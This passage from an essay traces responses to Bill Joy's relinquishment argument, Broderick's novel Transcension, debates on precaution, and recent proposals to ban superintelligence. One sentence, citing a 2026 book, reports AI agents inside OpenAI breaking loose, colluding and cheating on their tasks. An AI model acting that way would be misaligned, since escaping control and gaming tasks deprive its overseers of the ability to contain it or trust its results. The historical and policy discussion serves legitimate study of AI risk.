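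Elsewhere he connected the Relinquishment with a low-technology religious enclave, which sounds much smaller than a throttled world. Blackford's 2002 review, *Post-human Futures*, describes a setting that fits both accounts. A powerful AI called the Aleph controls the Earth, and ordinary human beings survive only in small enclaves it has set aside. All of these societies have given up advancing technology, but "to greatly varying extents". The strictest is the Valley of the God of One's Choice, which bans all technology and which Kirkus Reviews (2002) compares to a Mennonite compound. Amanda, the heroine, lives outside it among people whom the publisher's synopsis, Hachette's *Transcension*, calls "smug but cautious adherents of science". They have supersonic underground trains, and they prolong adolescence medically, so Amanda is still a teenager at nearly thirty. The Relinquishment therefore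 seems to cover everyone who remains, with the Valley as its extreme case.

The book is fairly gentle with people who refuse technology. Amanda and her friend Vikram talk Mathewmark, a young man from the Valley, into helping them reach one of the trains for a dangerous ride. Vikram dies and Mathewmark suffers severe brain damage. Doctors restore him with computer circuitry, which his own people condemn. Readers are unlikely to take their side, but Amanda's stunt caused his injury. According to Publishers Weekly's *TRANSCENSION*, Broderick shows how silly people can be when they choose isolation, and believes that technology offers new chances for "unity and growth". In *Transcension*, Howe (2005) found almost every character likable, including those who stand in the way of progress.

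The Aleph's role makes the story less favorable to the Relinquishment. The people of the enclaves haven't prevented superintelligence, and they keep their way of life only because a superintelligence allows it. At the end the solar system is dismantled and everyone passes into a larger universe, including the people of the Valley, whatever they had chosen. There they live "happily ever after", though according to the synopsis this is for mind-boggling values of "happily".

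Yudkowsky (2002), in *BOOK*, warmly recommended the novel but had "issues with Aleph", a character he said he had not created. Joy would also have objected, because the story's happy ending depends on a machine turning out to be benevolent. As a novelist, Broderick could make the machine benevolent, but he had said in Perth that nobody could guess what such a machine would want.

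## Where Broderick stood among the replies to Joy

Broderick was one of many who answered Joy in 2000 and 2001, and far from the best known. In *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), a press release of 18 May, the institute's president, the philosopher Max More, announced that Kurzweil, the artist Natasha Vita-More and "a growing roster of transhumanist thinkers" had joined him in rebutting the essay, but he didn't mention Broderick.

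Most of the 85 responses to Joy that Wired printed in its July issue, over about ten pages, were favourable, according to a member of the extropians' list in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000). This reader had expected people to attack Joy, as the list had done, and was disappointed. The publisher Tim O'Reilly wished that political leaders would be moved by Joy's words. The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of a technologist confessing to a moral crisis in public, though he may have been teasing. Some of the writers were only applauding Joy for raising the subject, so the responses are weaker support for relinquishment than they seem. The 85 letters were also not a representative sample of opinion.

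The longer replies differed over whether the danger was real, whether anyone could stop the research, and whether anyone should.

### Who believed in the danger

Several of the people most opposed to relinquishment agreed with Joy about the danger. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that in debates he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the technologies impossible. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thought self-replicating nanomachines were at least ten years away and probably more than twenty.

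Max More took nanotechnology and runaway AI seriously, but in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* he called genetic engineering an insignificant danger by comparison and left it out. That was probably a mistake, since a plague could be created without nanotechnology or AI. Within a year Joy could cite Australian researchers who had accidentally created a disease that killed mice while trying to engineer a contraceptive vaccine for them.

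Yudkowsky told the extropians' list in February 2001 that Joy's threats were all "more or less real" and that only his remedies were unworkable. Yudkowsky wrote that if aliens landed, Joy would run around screaming, while the Men in Black, whom Yudkowsky tried to be like, would ask to see the aliens' passports. Another member, Michael Butler, answered in *Re: Bill Joy again* (2001) that Joy was doing them all a favour by shouting "fire", because somebody would now have to deal with his concerns.

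Broderick belongs in this group, since he told his Perth audience that Joy was right to be concerned. The real skeptics expected less of the technology. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in a passage that the Foresight Institute excerpted, compared worrying about escaped nanomachines to worrying about the side effects of time travel. Brown and Duguid recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that a uranium plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car. They thought Joy was making a similar leap from what is possible in theory to what people will build. They also pointed out that replication depends on the environment. An invasive seaweed spreads only where the water suits it and nothing eats it, and they expected the first artificial replicators to be fragile and to depend on conditions people controlled.

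This skepticism has held up well for nanotechnology and badly for AI. Brown and Duguid thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They wrote that artificial life would remain a metaphor until machines could do things among themselves like enter a debate, survive a committee meeting or reach an agreement. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI that year. The agents debated, pressured one another, chose leaders and worked together to cheat on their tasks.

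### How much people could give up

More put the chance of a successful worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and fairly easy to detect, and six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that promised cures, wealth and military power. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because only responsible people would obey it. Broderick was less absolute, allowing that moratoriums might cause some delay.

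Kurzweil asked how much technology people should give up. Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to abandon all modern technology. Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted to abandon whole fields. Kurzweil considered this hopeless too, because many unconnected projects were leading to nanotechnology as part of a general trend towards smaller devices. He thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with all the expertise.

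Kurzweil's alternative, fine-grained relinquishment, was to give up specific dangerous capabilities but continue the rest of the work in the field. The Foresight Institute had proposed that nanotechnologists agree not to build any physical object that could copy itself in a natural environment. The researcher Ralph Merkle had suggested a "broadcast architecture", in which a machine doesn't carry the instructions for copying itself and must get them from a secure central server. If such machines escaped, they couldn't multiply without the server. Kurzweil told Wired that fine-grained relinquishment wouldn't solve the problem by itself but would give people more time to develop defences.

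Part of Kurzweil's own case counts against this. With some embarrassment, he quoted Kaczynski's argument that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and much else. If that is true, it will also be difficult to pick out the dangerous capabilities. Merkle's design avoids this problem because it changes how people build a machine, not what they are allowed to know. But that also means it can't stop someone who understands the machine from building one without the safeguard. As More pointed out, less cautious developers would refuse even fine-grained limits. Such limits therefore protect much better against accidents than against attacks, both of which Joy feared.

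Kurzweil relied on defences against attacks, and the history of computer viruses encouraged him. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated their damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He argued that people would respond far more intensely to a virus that could kill. They would also have to respond much sooner, because a dead population, unlike lost data, cannot be restored from a backup, and a replicator that doubled every hour would number more than a billion after thirty hours.

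Vinge liked the idea of granularity but added a warning in the same issue of Wired: "Categories of relinquishment that require nonrelinquished enforcement are probably bad." He didn't elaborate, but he probably meant that if the police need advanced nanotechnology to catch people who are developing it, the world has given the police a monopoly on it instead of giving it up. Broderick's *Transcension* comes close to an extreme case, since its low-technology enclaves exist under the control of a superintelligent machine.

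Broderick doesn't seem to have discussed fine-grained relinquishment specifically. His list of seven routes to the Spike is an argument against stopping everything, which Kurzweil didn't propose. The genetic off switch he later described in "Trans and Post" is the same sort of safeguard as Merkle's server. Broderick could probably have accepted much of what Kurzweil proposed without changing his mind about Joy.

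The best evidence that people can slow a technology came from Brown and Duguid. In 1974 experts predicted about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only around a hundred. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until consumers, regulators and protesters turned against them. Aventis earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up where it shouldn't have. Brown and Duguid concluded that institutions could slow a technology, and that delay is "not necessarily bad", particularly when speed is part of the problem. They thought Joy had overlooked institutions and relied instead on individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work, which seemed to them a feeble answer to the threat he described.

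Their two examples, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, later diverged. The United States still has only about a hundred reactors, but farmers around the world now plant several times as much land with modified crops as they did in 2000. The crops fit Broderick's prediction that technology would be delayed but not stopped, while the reactors don't fit it nearly as well. But reactors cost billions of dollars each and can't copy themselves, unlike the technologies Joy feared.

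### Whether survival comes first

Max More thought relinquishment would be wrong even if it worked. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little and disbelief risks eternal damnation. Giving up technology to avoid extinction looks like an equally good bet only if people lose little by it and it greatly improves the odds. He denied both conditions. He argued that billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the technologies might cure, and he called ageing and death a "serial extinction of humanity" that people tolerate because it happens one person at a time.

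This is a fair criticism of Joy, who said little about how relinquishment would harm the sick. But More also argued that even if relinquishment did improve humanity's chances, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress, because he found "mere survival" inadequate. Extinction would end the search for knowledge, so a person with More's values has a strong reason to put survival first. Broderick didn't go as far as More. He called the risks worth taking, which implies that risks above some level would not be.

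Joy's position became less clear. In a talk at the Pop!Tech conference in 2000, he said he was simply calling for a return to common sense. The Wired story that the Foresight Institute excerpted added that some people had misinterpreted him as wanting to ban certain kinds of research. If they did misinterpret him, the mistake is understandable, because he had asked people to limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

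A few months later Joy sounded much more severe. Scheinin (2001), in *Guiding Science*, reported on a forum at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco, where Joy suggested that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes even if a new therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. He could imagine "letting someone suffer to protect the group". He also wanted companies to include the risk of catastrophe in their accounts, and limits on free speech to stop dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. These remarks are consistent with his earlier statement only if common sense sometimes requires people to give up research, which is roughly what his critics had accused him of believing.

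Most of the panel disagreed with Joy. Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon, offered to close her laboratory if Joy would shut Sun, whose fast computers had made her work possible. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, objected to giving up knowledge of the human genome over speculation about what sinister people might do. The philosopher Philip Clayton was more sympathetic. He compared technology to a supertanker that people can slowly steer but cannot stop. This is very near Broderick's view, but Clayton used the comparison to urge the others to take Joy seriously.

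### Precaution and the proactionary principle

Joy's argument has much in common with the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that when serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Kerr's objection to the moratorium on modified crops, that nobody can prove something will never cause harm, is a serious problem for a strict reading of Wingspread but does not apply to Rio.

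Precaution makes most sense when nobody can undo a mistake, and extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to learn from it. Suppose a technology has a 95 percent chance of producing a benefit worth 100 and a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Going ahead now is worth 45 on average (95 minus 50), so it is a good bet if the choice is now or never. But suppose a year of study would reveal which outcome to expect, and waiting would reduce the benefit to 90. People who wait get 90 if the technology is safe, and if it isn't, they don't build it and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 85.5 on average, almost twice as much. There would be much less reason to wait if people could start, discover the problem and turn back with little loss.

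Waiting a year has no advantage if people learn nothing in that time. They then face the same gamble with a smaller prize, worth 35.5. A broad ban on research might cause this by stopping the work that would have shown what was safe. So the strongest argument for precaution favours a pause with a research programme, and it supports Broderick's "think-ahead program" better than it supports abandoning a field for good. It also requires people to do the thinking before they build the dangerous thing, a condition Broderick never set.

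In 2004, More proposed a rival rule, the proactionary principle. It starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is extremely valuable, so anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to justify the restriction. Under the principle, restrictions should be based on the available science, not popular fears. People should consider the benefits they would lose through a restriction, and keep it in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm. More set out the principle again in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

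The proactionary principle is less permissive than it sounds when applied to extinction, because the harm is so large that even a small probability of it could justify a severe restriction. The Rio version of the precautionary principle calls for cost-effective measures, so applying it also involves counting costs. The two rules differ most when nobody knows how likely the harm is. Strict precaution would then stop the work, whereas More would let it continue until somebody made a case against it. Broderick was on More's side here, since he was willing to go ahead without knowing what a superintelligence would want.

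### From hastening the singularity to banning it

Yudkowsky has since moved closer to Joy than anyone else in this debate. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), the source of the seventh route on Broderick's list, he set out what it would take to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to do it, which became the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2025 he and Nate Soares called for an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has worked out such an agreement in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, far fewer than the leading models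 need, and put any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s under international monitoring. Yudkowsky's remedy covers only AI, but it is as drastic as the ones he called unworkable in 2001. It is also easier to verify than Joy's, since sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025 and inspectors can count them.

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed a ban, unveiling a US bill that would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), promised prison terms of up to 20 years. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors define superintelligence partly as AI that can match human performance across a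 broad range of tasks, which arguably covers some systems already in use. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and by early December it had not become law. The day before the unveiling, President Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", the kind of competition Broderick expected to defeat any ban. But the bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Casar, hardly the "Luddite demagogue" Broderick had in mind, said the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).
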